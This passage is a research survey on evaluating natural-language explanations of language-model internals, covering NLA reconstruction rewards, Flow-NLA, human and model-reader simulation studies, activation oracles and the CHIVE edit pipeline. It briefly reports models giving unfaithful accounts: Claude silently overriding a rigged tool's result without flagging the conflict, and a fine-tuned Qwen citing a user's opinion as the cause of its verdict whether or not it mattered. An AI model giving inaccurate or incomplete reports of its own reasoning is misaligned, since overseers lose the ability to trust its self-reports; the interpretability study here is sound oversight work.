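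A good reply is that Šekrst and Geld want explanations to make predictions that an intervention can refute, and the edit from reward to penalty provided one. Claude could have refuted it by continuing to give even numbers. Many readers also care less about whether a state is strictly a belief than about what the model will do if that state changes. The weaker reading is still useful to someone trying to predict the answer to a reworded prompt.

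A defender can also point out that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat the score as proof. In one of their cases, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that Claude had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. A separate method, which traces the influence of SAE features on the output, supported this account. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge these checks but worry that they are hardest to carry out for hidden goals and deception, where there is no known answer to compare with in a production model.

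Steering does not need a known answer, and Šekrst and Geld propose it as a routine test. They suggest editing a characterising clause and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the clause no support, and the tool should mark the clause as unverified. If it does, the next step is to steer with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether the model behaves as the clause predicts. They would also like tools to display identifying and characterising clauses separately.

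This test has a weakness that neither side resolves. The steering direction depends on how the reconstructor translates two texts, and a researcher who wrote both texts by hand might get much the same direction. Successful steering would then show that the reconstructor maps "penalty" to the model's representation of that concept, but not that the verbalizer described the original activation correctly. A useful control would be to make the same edit in an explanation of an unrelated activation. If the resulting direction steered the model equally well, the steering result would be weak evidence for the original explanation.

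### Information that earns no reward

Squared error has a further limitation, which would remain even if every claim were true and the reconstructor were perfect. Lek and colleagues derive it from the fact that one explanation usually fits many activations. Let H be any of the activations that fit, and let u be the reconstructor's answer. Training scales both to length 1, so the squared error is

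‖H − u‖² = ‖H‖² + ‖u‖² − 2H·u = 2 − 2H·u

The reconstructor has to give the same answer for every H that fits. If μ is the average of these activations, the average error is 2 − 2μ·u. This is smallest when u points in the same direction as μ, and then μ·u equals the length of μ:

lowest average error = 2 − 2‖μ‖

The explanation can therefore improve the best possible score only by making the average longer. Ruling out some activations without changing the average does not improve that score.

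Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, pointing right, left, up and down. An explanation narrows them to the horizontal pair. The table adds two other explanations for comparison.

| Explanation | Activations that fit | Average μ | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all four | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "horizontal" | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "right or up" | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
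| "right" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" each rule out half of the possibilities, but only "right or up" lowers the error.

Something similar could happen with the shop's assistant. Suppose its activations move one way when the customer paid and the opposite way when someone else did. An explanation that the refund depends on who paid, without saying who did, would leave the average unchanged and so would not reduce squared error, even though it might be exactly what a reader needed. Real activations will rarely cancel out exactly, so in practice squared error is more likely to understate the value of such information than to miss it completely.

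The reward can also miss information from layers that the reconstructor doesn't rebuild. Bazzani and Mossing trained a verbalizer on activations from 28 layers, but their reconstructor rebuilt only layer 24 because rebuilding more layers had brought no clear benefit. They point out that the verbalizer may leave out useful information from the other layers if it doesn't help rebuild layer 24.

### Flow-NLA

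Lek and colleagues designed Flow-NLA to reward the information that squared error misses. Its reconstructor no longer has to produce the activation from the explanation alone. It also receives a noisy copy of the activation,

x = ah + bε

where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. Its task is to work out which part of x is noise, with the explanation as a guide. Many image generators learn by a similar denoising method.

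In the example with four directions, suppose that the true activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy, after rescaling, is (0.55, 0.5). For the noise level that Lek and colleagues use in their illustration, the probabilities work out as follows:

| | No explanation | "Horizontal" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the true activation | 51% | 96% |
| (0, 1) | 44% | 0% |
| (0, −1) | 3% | 0% |
| (−1, 0) | 2% | 4% |
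| Best estimate | (0.48, 0.41) | (0.91, 0) |
| Squared error | 0.44 | 0.01 |

The noisy copy makes left unlikely but can hardly distinguish right from up. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up, so the two together show that the answer is almost certainly right. The explanation now gets a reward, even though the activations that fit it still average to zero.

The full reward adds up the errors over a range of noise levels:

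R = −½ ∫ (average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²) dλ

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and λ is the logarithm of a²/b², which is high when the copy is nearly clean. A nearly clean copy already reveals the answer, so the explanation makes little difference. With almost pure noise, the task is close to ordinary reconstruction. Most of the useful signal comes from the noise levels in between. Over the whole range, "horizontal" scores about 0.69 (ln 2) higher than no explanation, which matches the information gained by halving the possibilities.

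Lek and colleagues trained NLAs with both rewards and scored them with the same judges as before. The first three columns show percentage scores on the prediction tasks, and the last shows the number of defects per explanation.

| Model and reward | Classification | Continuation | Behaviour | False or unsupported claims | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, squared error | 79.7 | 97.6 | 74.9 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
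| Qwen2.5 7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 96.6 | 72.9 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B, squared error | 84.2 | 96.2 | 82.4 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 96.2 | 84.8 | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B, squared error | 77.5 | 96.0 | 73.6 | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 95.4 | 69.6 | 72.8% | 0.75 |

With Flow-NLA, the share of false or unsupported claims was 9 to 17 percentage points lower and the number of writing defects was a third to a half lower, but most claims were still false or unsupported.

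The derivation predicts somewhat different improvements. If squared error fails to reward some information, a reward that includes it should make the explanations more informative. Yet the scores on the prediction tasks barely changed, and predictions of behaviour got slightly worse for two of the three models. Flow-NLA was also no better at telling very similar texts apart. The explanations did become more accurate and better written, but the new reward doesn't measure those qualities either. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that denoising can still reward unsupported wording, and that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the gains to the new reward alone.

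## Prediction tasks with human readers

The most direct way to test whether an explanation helps a person is to ask them to predict what the model will do, with and without the explanation. Reconstructors, probes and steering experiments don't need a human reader.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim described two prediction tasks in 2017. In forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what change to the input would produce a different one. Later researchers usually make the change themselves and ask people to predict the new output, which is easier to score than people's own suggestions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines counterfactual simulation in this later sense.

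In forward simulation, a reader predicts whether the assistant will grant the customer with the cracked vase a refund. In counterfactual simulation, the reader learns that the assistant refused and predicts whether it would still refuse if she had bought the vase herself.

Forward simulation is an unreliable test if the explanation gives away the answer. For example, an explanation of the activation just before the reply might contain the words "polite refusal". A reader could then predict the refusal correctly without knowing why the assistant refused or what it would tell the next customer. One remedy is to give people explanations for some inputs and test them on others. Another is counterfactual simulation, because the reader already knows the original output and gains nothing from seeing it repeated.

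The test also needs a condition without the explanation. Suppose readers with an explanation correctly predict the answer to 80% of changed messages. If only a fifth of the changes affect the answer, someone who always predicts "no change" will also score 80%. Researchers can test the same people before and after they see the explanations, or randomly assign people to a group with explanations or a group without. Testing the same people rules out differences in ability, but participants get practice and a second look at the questions. Separate groups avoid that problem but require more participants.

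### Five methods and 32 students

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first experiment with all of these controls. Three earlier studies had tested people on the same examples the explanations covered. The design is still a good template, although the two models it used are now outdated. One was a small network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

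The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten came back for a second test, and the researchers collected 2,166 responses in all. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original. Half of the edits changed the output. The forward test included equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs, so students could not score well just by giving the correct answer.

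Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME lists the words or facts that counted most for or against the output. Anchor gives a rule under which the model almost always produces the same output. The prototype method shows a similar example, and the decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the output flips. The fifth kind, a composite, combined the other four.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations. The two pairs of columns divide the same responses in different ways.

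| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Without explanations, the students were right about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on income records. The margins of error on the changes are between 8 and 13 points, and only LIME on income records and the prototype method in the counterfactual test produced gains clearly above zero. Among 20 comparisons, one such result would be expected by chance, so both need repeating. The experiment was too small to detect a gain of five points, so it doesn't show that the other methods are useless.

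No group of students repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for part of the gains. Practice probably had little effect in the forward test, where students also saw everything twice and the average change was close to zero.

Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the composite got the highest average ratings on both kinds of data. But a student's rating of an explanation did not predict whether that student got the answer right. For film reviews, the estimated effect of a rating of 5 instead of 4 was between a 2.9-point loss in accuracy and a 5.2-point gain. A weak link is still possible, but ratings can't replace a test of whether an explanation helps people answer correctly.

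One of their failures shows that a reader making counterfactual predictions needs to know whether the output depends on the detail the explanation mentions. The model had classified a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as its rule. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes, and the output became negative. The rule covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help predict the new output. Across all the methods, students got 7 of 13 predictions right after seeing the explanations, no better than before. An NLA explanation that mentions a present has the same problem, because the reader can't tell from it whether the refund depends on the present.

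Other experiments from this period had mixed results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes earlier work in which people tried to predict a model's answers to questions about images. In that work, highlighting the parts of the image that influenced the answer did not help people predict it.

### Explanations that models write about themselves

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied counterfactual simulation to explanations in ordinary English. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and explained their answers. The researchers had language models write related questions. Crowd workers who had passed a qualifying exam then inferred from the explanation how the model would answer each one, or marked that the explanation did not settle it. The main score is

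precision = (inferences that match the model's real answer) / (questions that the explanation settles)

In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't. The explanation was factually sound but misleading about how the model would answer a related question.

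Precision was 81% when GPT-4 reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained its answer afterwards. For GPT-3.5, both figures were about 77%. Precision does depend on the quality of the explanation, since it fell from 83% to 38% when the models had to justify the answer they had not chosen. But nobody made predictions without an explanation, so these figures don't show how much the explanations improved predictions. Readers might have guessed many of the answers from the original question and answer alone.

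Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and coherent it seemed. They compared four explanations per question and found that plausibility correlated with precision at between 0.01 and 0.02. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38, so noise in the ratings is unlikely to obscure a strong relationship.

Hase and Bansal had found much the same with very different explanations, so it is risky to treat approval as evidence that an explanation helps. A tool trained on approval could become more convincing without becoming more useful. This kind of approval includes contractors' preference for OpenAI's higher-scoring neuron descriptions and language-model judges' preference for an NLA's explanations after accuracy training.

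GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models now. Much of the later work on self-explanations, including *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), uses language models as the readers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth used both people and models. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a changed question, such as "Do some birds fly?" in place of "Do all birds fly?". They predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed question first without its explanation, a condition Chen and colleagues had left out, and then with it.

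Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain that could be chance, since there were about 100 questions for each of seven kinds of change. The largest gain, six points, came when the new question added background facts. Average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may come from considering a question for the second time, but people became much more confident without becoming much more accurate, which makes them less likely to check whether they are right.

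The volunteers' written reasons suggest that an explanation helped most when it stated a criterion that also applied to the changed question. Volunteers could also abandon a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and this led a volunteer to predict that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

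### Predicting the activity of a component

Most human studies of a model's internals concern single components. The largest, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), used a method from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 components of nine image models. For each component, they saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more.

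With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Synthetic images, generated to activate the component as strongly as possible, helped less. The two new images in these trials came from the extremes of the component's activity. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme images, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. The components that people found easiest in the original task were not reliably the easiest in the harder one. People had learned to recognise the strongest cases, and OpenAI's neuron descriptions also did best on such cases.

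In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (also known as *Beyond Top Activations*), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested written explanations of neurons using images rather than text. They criticise the common practice of showing raters only the images that activate a neuron most, because this can hide that an explanation is too broad. Sampling only the texts that activate a neuron most can do the same. Their raters judged whether the explanation's concept appeared in each of a wide range of images. The score was the correlation between these judgements and the neuron's activity, which makes it a simulation score with people as the simulator.

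Human error matters a lot in such a test, and the crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 images, a rater with that error rate will find about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the problem by combining several ratings with an estimate of how common the concept is, and by choosing the most informative images to show. These steps cut the cost of their evaluation from $108,000 to $720, which makes human tests of component explanations more practical.

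For language models, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested whether people could recognise an SAE feature without a written label. Readers saw five short texts, four of which activated the feature, and had to find the one that did not. Doshi-Velez and Kim count this kind of odd-one-out task as forward simulation. On 56 features from a small model, human accuracy averaged 65%, against 20% for guessing, and 78% on texts that activated the feature most strongly. The readers were the researchers themselves, so people new to the field might do worse. But if a few examples are enough for a person to recognise a feature, tests of a label have to compare it with those examples as well as with no explanation.

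In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen participants to describe what activated two SAE features of an image model, and then to predict the features' activity in different parts of new images. Most correctly identified the features as "branches" and "water" but found the predictions harder, so naming a feature correctly evidently does not make someone good at predicting its activity. Their average simulation scores were 0.51 and 0.63. The language model Gemma, working from written captions of the images, scored 0.66 and 0.88.

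The same study compared reconstruction with simulation scores for 27 combinations of SAE, image model and image collection. The SAEs explained between 89% and 99% of the variance in the activations, but Gemma's average simulation scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still have features that Gemma can hardly predict from their explanations. Some scores may be low because the captions leave out visual detail. The SAEs also reconstruct activations from feature values rather than from the English explanations, and the human survey was too small to show whether better reconstruction helps people.

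Other recent studies collect ratings from people instead of predictions. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators judged whether interpretations of 40 SAE features were plausible, and each agreed with the automatic score on whether an interpretation was acceptable for at least 37 of the features. Given the plausibility results of Hase and Bansal and of Chen and colleagues, it would be unwise to treat this agreement as evidence of uplift.

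A search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no study that measured people's uplift from NLA explanations or any other round-trip explanations. The search did not cover blog posts or news, so it may have missed an informal test. The critique by Šekrst and Geld is conceptual and reports no experiment with readers. Existing human studies are a poor guide to what such a study would find, because their participants worked with example images, short labels or a model's reasoning about a question. An NLA gives the reader a long passage about one moment of processing, and many of its specific claims are false.

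### Language models in place of people

Several studies have given people and language models the same task, and agreement between the people and the models varies widely. Besides those above, *C²R* (2026) had three people label 30 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B and predict when the features would fire, then compared the people with GPT-5 mini.

| Study | Task | Agreement between people and model |
|---|---|---|
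| *C²R* | Predict when a feature fires | 97.3% of predictions the same; correlation of 0.74 between scores |
| Paulo and Belrose | Find the text that doesn't activate a feature | Rank correlation of 0.85 over 56 features (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | Predict a feature's activity in an image | Correlation of 0.62 over 14 images (Gemma) |
| Chen and colleagues | Infer an answer from a self-explanation | Kappa of 0.49 (GPT-4), against 0.50 between people |
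| Hong and Roth | Predict an answer to a changed question | 60% of answers the same without explanations, 59% with them |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By this measure, GPT-4 was as good a stand-in for a person as another person was, though people did not agree with each other very closely. The older GPT-3 was a worse stand-in, at 0.34. The 0.62 figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

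Models match people most closely when the task is to recognise a pattern in examples. They are harder to substitute for human readers when the task is to predict what another model will do. Agreement on 60% of yes-or-no answers is not much better than the 50% expected from two readers tossing coins.

Two readers can give mostly the same answers and still gain different amounts from an explanation, so high agreement would not show that it helps them equally. In Hong and Roth's study, people gained 2 percentage points from the explanations, the stronger model judge about 15 and the weaker one about 30. The comparison is not quite fair because the model judges saw a wider set of questions and explanations. They could also decline to answer, while people had to guess, so part of the models' gain may come from answering more often. Still, a researcher who had tested only models would have concluded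 that the explanations helped a great deal.

Stand-ins for human readers predate these language models. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained simple algorithms to use explanations and reports that the algorithms' results matched those of people in user studies. Of the three earlier automatic evaluations it lists that had their own user studies, only one matched the human results.

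No simple correction turns a model's result into a person's. Gemma was better than people at predicting feature activity, whereas Paulo and Belrose found that people were usually better than Claude at finding the odd text out. There are at least three reasons to expect models and people to perform differently with NLA explanations.

People tire of long text and also forget it. During the prediction rounds, some of Hase and Bansal's students had trouble remembering what they had learned from 16 explained examples. The composite explanation contained everything in LIME's, and students liked it, but on income records it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, while LIME alone raised it by 11.3. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that additional material can make the useful part harder to find.

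People may also trust fluent prose more, as the jump in confidence among Hong and Roth's volunteers suggests. Many readers will come to an NLA expecting to trust it. Anthropic presented the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", and Šekrst and Geld point to news reports that repeated the language of thoughts, which the technical paper avoids. Nobody seems to have measured how this framing affects readers.

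Finally, discounting false details takes work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for recurring claims, which means comparing several long explanations of the same text. A language model can do this in seconds, while a person with one explanation on the screen may believe the name or quotation in it. But Karvonen and colleagues found that confident, specific and often wrong explanations made even their strongest model readers worse at predicting behaviour, though they helped the weaker ones.

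## Prediction tasks with a language model as the reader

A language model can make thousands of predictions, enough to detect a gain of a few percentage points that a small study with people would miss. But the model may answer correctly without using the explanation, so the result depends on the baseline, which is the model's score when it isn't given an explanation.

### Answers that don't need the activation

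Early tests of verbalizers often lacked a suitable baseline. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a popular test with two kinds of verbalizer. In this test, the explained model processes a text that mentions a country, such as the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the activations. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a copy of the model, without further training, and gives the copy a sentence to complete. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the copy to answer questions about activations and gives it the activations for the whole text.

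The baseline was the same model given the text and the question but no activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline was right 64% of the time on average, LIT 64% and Patchscopes 38%. For Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A verbalizer can therefore score well on this test without conveying anything that the text doesn't already provide.

Li and colleagues then showed how a verbalizer could do this. They trained a separate model to recover the input text from Llama's activations, then gave the recovered text and the question to an ordinary Llama, which answered correctly 64% of the time, the same as LIT. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion and attributes many apparent successes of activation oracles to it. An oracle can paraphrase the text near the activation, or answer from its own general knowledge,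 and appear to have read the model's internal state.

Researchers can write questions that make text inversion harder. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut a model's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text. They still concluded that in many settings, reading the model's reasoning could give the same insight.

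### Facts that only one model knows

To give the explained model facts that the verbalizer lacked, Li and colleagues wrote biographies of imaginary people and interviews with them. Each person had a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They trained only the explained model on these texts, so the verbalizer could get the answers only from the activations or by guessing from the person's name.

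The data had three versions. In the first, the attributes fitted the names, so that someone with a name typical of a country came from that country, for example. The second shuffled the attributes among the people, and the third used invented names and attributes. The table shows how often each method gave the right country for the Llama model.

| Attributes | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
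| Fit the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT scored 72% with the original attributes but only 3% with the shuffled ones, which suggests that the higher score didn't come from reading the model's activations. When the verbalizers were given activations from the model trained on shuffled attributes, their answers matched the original attributes better than the ones that model had learned. With invented attributes, both verbalizers got every answer wrong in all six categories.

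The researchers also reversed the arrangement, training the verbalizer, but not the explained model, on invented biographies. A faithful verbalizer would have had nothing to report. But depending on the category, LIT gave the biographies' answer 12% to 45% of the time, and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each category had at most ten possible answers. Even those guesses came from the verbalizer's own training, because the explained model had never learned the list of possible answers.

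The zeros are weaker evidence about whether verbalizers can read activations. In a version where both models had learned the biographies, a linear probe trained on the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. Much of the information may have been missing from the activations or hard to extract, which could explain why verbalizers failed to report it. The models were also small.

There is good evidence that verbalizers sometimes convey information that is not in the input text. The oracles in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) recovered biographical facts that researchers had trained into a model and that were absent from the input, even though the oracles had not been trained on activations from any retrained model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one NLA to three versions of the same model, each trained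 to hint at a different secret word. The explanations differed even though the input text was identical, which text inversion cannot explain.

So verbalizers can convey more than the text does, but a high score doesn't prove that they did.

### Unexpected behaviours and edited prompts

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether explanations help a reader who already has the transcript. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd behaviour in ordinary use and finds its causes by editing the prompt. Researchers don't plant the behaviour, so they don't know in advance what to look for, as they would if they had inserted a misleading hint.

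CHIVE takes most of its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, flags unexpected behaviour, and writes a yes-or-no question that can detect it in a single answer. The behaviour has to occur in at least 30% of the answers. Opus then runs about 10 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers, and has Claude Sonnet 4.6 count how many show the behaviour. Finally, a judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed cause. Each investigation costs about $1.90 in Claude fees.

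One investigation concerned a short function in a user's animation script:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first term is a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. Google's Gemma 3 27B worked through these steps correctly but then usually summarised the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When Opus renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", leaving the arithmetic unchanged, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. It had treated the first number as an upper limit because of the original names.

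Karvonen and colleagues take the correct answers from measured results because Opus's written account of a cause can be partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it moved it by at most 15. They discard claims with changes in between, so that random variation among 30 answers rarely produces a wrong label.

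| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the mistake | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% | True |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% | Discarded |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% | Discarded |
| Add a comment explaining the arithmetic | 73% | False |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% | False |

The false claims are hard to dismiss because they come from hypotheses that Opus thought worth testing. For example, a reader could reasonably expect a comment that explains the arithmetic to prevent an arithmetic mistake. Each investigation contributes at most two true claims and two false ones.

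The researchers also removed claims with a vague cause, edits that changed several things at once, and results that a second attempt did not reproduce. For Gemma, this reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294, of which 682 were true.

The reader in the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8, receives the transcript, the behaviour, its original rate and a description of the edit. A model that did not know the result wrote this description, so the wording could not reveal it. The reader then states the probability that the claim is true. In the baseline condition, it has only this information. In the other conditions, it can also use one tool up to five times. With an activation oracle, it picks a stretch of the transcript and asks a question about it. With an NLA or an SAE, it picks up to 32 positions per call and receives the NLA's explanation or the labels of the SAE's strongest features at each one.

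### Predictions with and without the tools

The score is the AUROC for ranking true claims above false ones, where guessing gives 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the experiment with two reader models from other companies. None of the tools improved any of the three models' scores.

| Reader | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
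| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The NLA made very little difference for Opus and GPT-5.5, but Gemini did much worse with it and lost almost half of its lead over guessing. All three models used the same NLA, so the harm depended on how Gemini chose positions and used the explanations it received.

None of the variations the researchers tried produced any uplift for Opus. They changed the number of tool calls and positions. On short transcripts, they gave Opus the NLA's explanation of every token at once, in case it had been picking the wrong tokens. They had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. They also restored the claims that the filters had removed.

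The tools did not help with Qwen3 8B either, whether or not it reasoned in writing before answering. With written reasoning, the baseline reader, which saw only the transcript, reached an AUROC of 0.87, perhaps because the reasoning contained clues. To test the tools where they had more room to help, the researchers looked only at claims where the baseline reader had been unsure. Its AUROC on those claims was 0.78, and the tools still did not improve it.

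The Gemma experiments used the NLA that Anthropic had released. Its explanations had done well in tests with the source text withheld, but they did not improve the predictions of a reader who could see the transcript.

### Causes and effects without the link

The tools did influence the reader. On the randomNum problem, the NLA's description of Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max" helped the reader suspect the names. Errors elsewhere offset such gains.

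To find out what was missing, Karvonen and colleagues examined NLA explanations for 952 of the claims. The explanations almost always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour. But a language-model judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 true claims, or 0.6%. Checking every token of the transcripts raised this share only to 1.2%, so the reader's choice of positions was not the main problem.

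As with the present and the refused refund, the reader could already see both things and needed to know whether one depended on the other.

Weaker hints were more common. A second judge, blind to which claims were true, found at least one hint of the proposed cause for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. The hints alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only reader on the same claims. Adding the hints to that reader's predictions raised its score by 0.001, so almost all the information in them was already in the transcript.

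The NLA also made the reader more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Of the answers that changed after the reader saw NLA explanations, more than 80% changed in that direction, whether or not the claim was true. Accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%. The reader may have treated a cause's absence from the explanations as evidence against it, which is risky because the explanations rarely name causes.

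This kind of inference sometimes worked. When asked for a small model to build a chatbot with, Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must "respond to user questions in natural language". From the transcript alone, the reader assigned a probability of 0.50 that this would change the recommendation. None of the NLA explanations mentioned the difference between models that can and cannot generate text. The reader inferred that Gemma was not taking this difference into account and that the reminder would not help, so it lowered its probability to 0.25. Gemma's recommendation did not change after the edit.

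In another case, the NLA explanations made the reader's prediction worse. A user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", the channel of a famous streamer. That name appeared only once in the prompt, as the default value for an unrelated tool. The transcript-only reader cited this default and gave a probability of 0.56 that changing it would affect the behaviour. The NLA explanations described Gemma as listing famous streamers, such as Ninja. With these explanations, the reader attributed the choice of xqc to fame and lowered the probability to 0.32. Changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

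The links could be missing for several reasons. The activations may not contain them, in which case finding a cause would require examining the model's weights or tracing its computation. Or the activations may contain them in a form that current tools don't reveal. A commenter on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about the work, suggested that some of the behaviours are simple habits from the training data, which would leave little processing to detect.

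Training for reconstruction may also favour the wrong parts of the activation. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, though their experiment involves no explanations in English. They trained a small network to edit a model's activations so that the model would respond as if someone had changed the prompt, for example by removing a suggestion that the author of a story was in the wrong. One version learned to reproduce the activations for the changed prompt, while another learned to reproduce the model's next-token predictions.

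The first version matched the activations better, but it recovered only 20.4% of the change in predictions for a DeepSeek model, against 47.8% for the second. For a Gemma model, it could move the predictions further from the target. The second version's better result is unsurprising, because it was trained on the quantity that the researchers measured. The Gemma result is more informative, because it shows that a closer match to the activations can come with worse behaviour. A reconstruction score might likewise give little weight to the details that determine what a model does next.

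### Stronger and weaker readers

Opus reads transcripts very well, so any explanation can add less. Karvonen and colleagues studied how the reader's ability affects uplift, using a different kind of explanation. They trained Qwen3 8B and the much larger Qwen3.5 397B on CHIVE's reports so that each model could explain its own behaviour when asked. The explanations listed causes and the prompt edits that would demonstrate them. Five readers, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, predicted the effects of edits with and without these explanations.

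Before this training, the models' explanations of themselves did not improve the readers' predictions. Afterwards, they helped the weakest readers and made the strongest ones worse. The trained models had learned to name specific edits confidently, but they were often wrong. Weak readers benefited from a rough indication of what mattered, but strong readers had often worked that out already and were misled by the false details.

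Another test suggests that the explanations were unreliable. Users asked the models to judge a moral dispute and added their own opinion. The trained Qwen3 8B's explanations attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of cases where that opinion had changed the verdict, and in 82% of cases where it had made little or no difference. The model had learned to give a plausible cause without learning when that cause applied.

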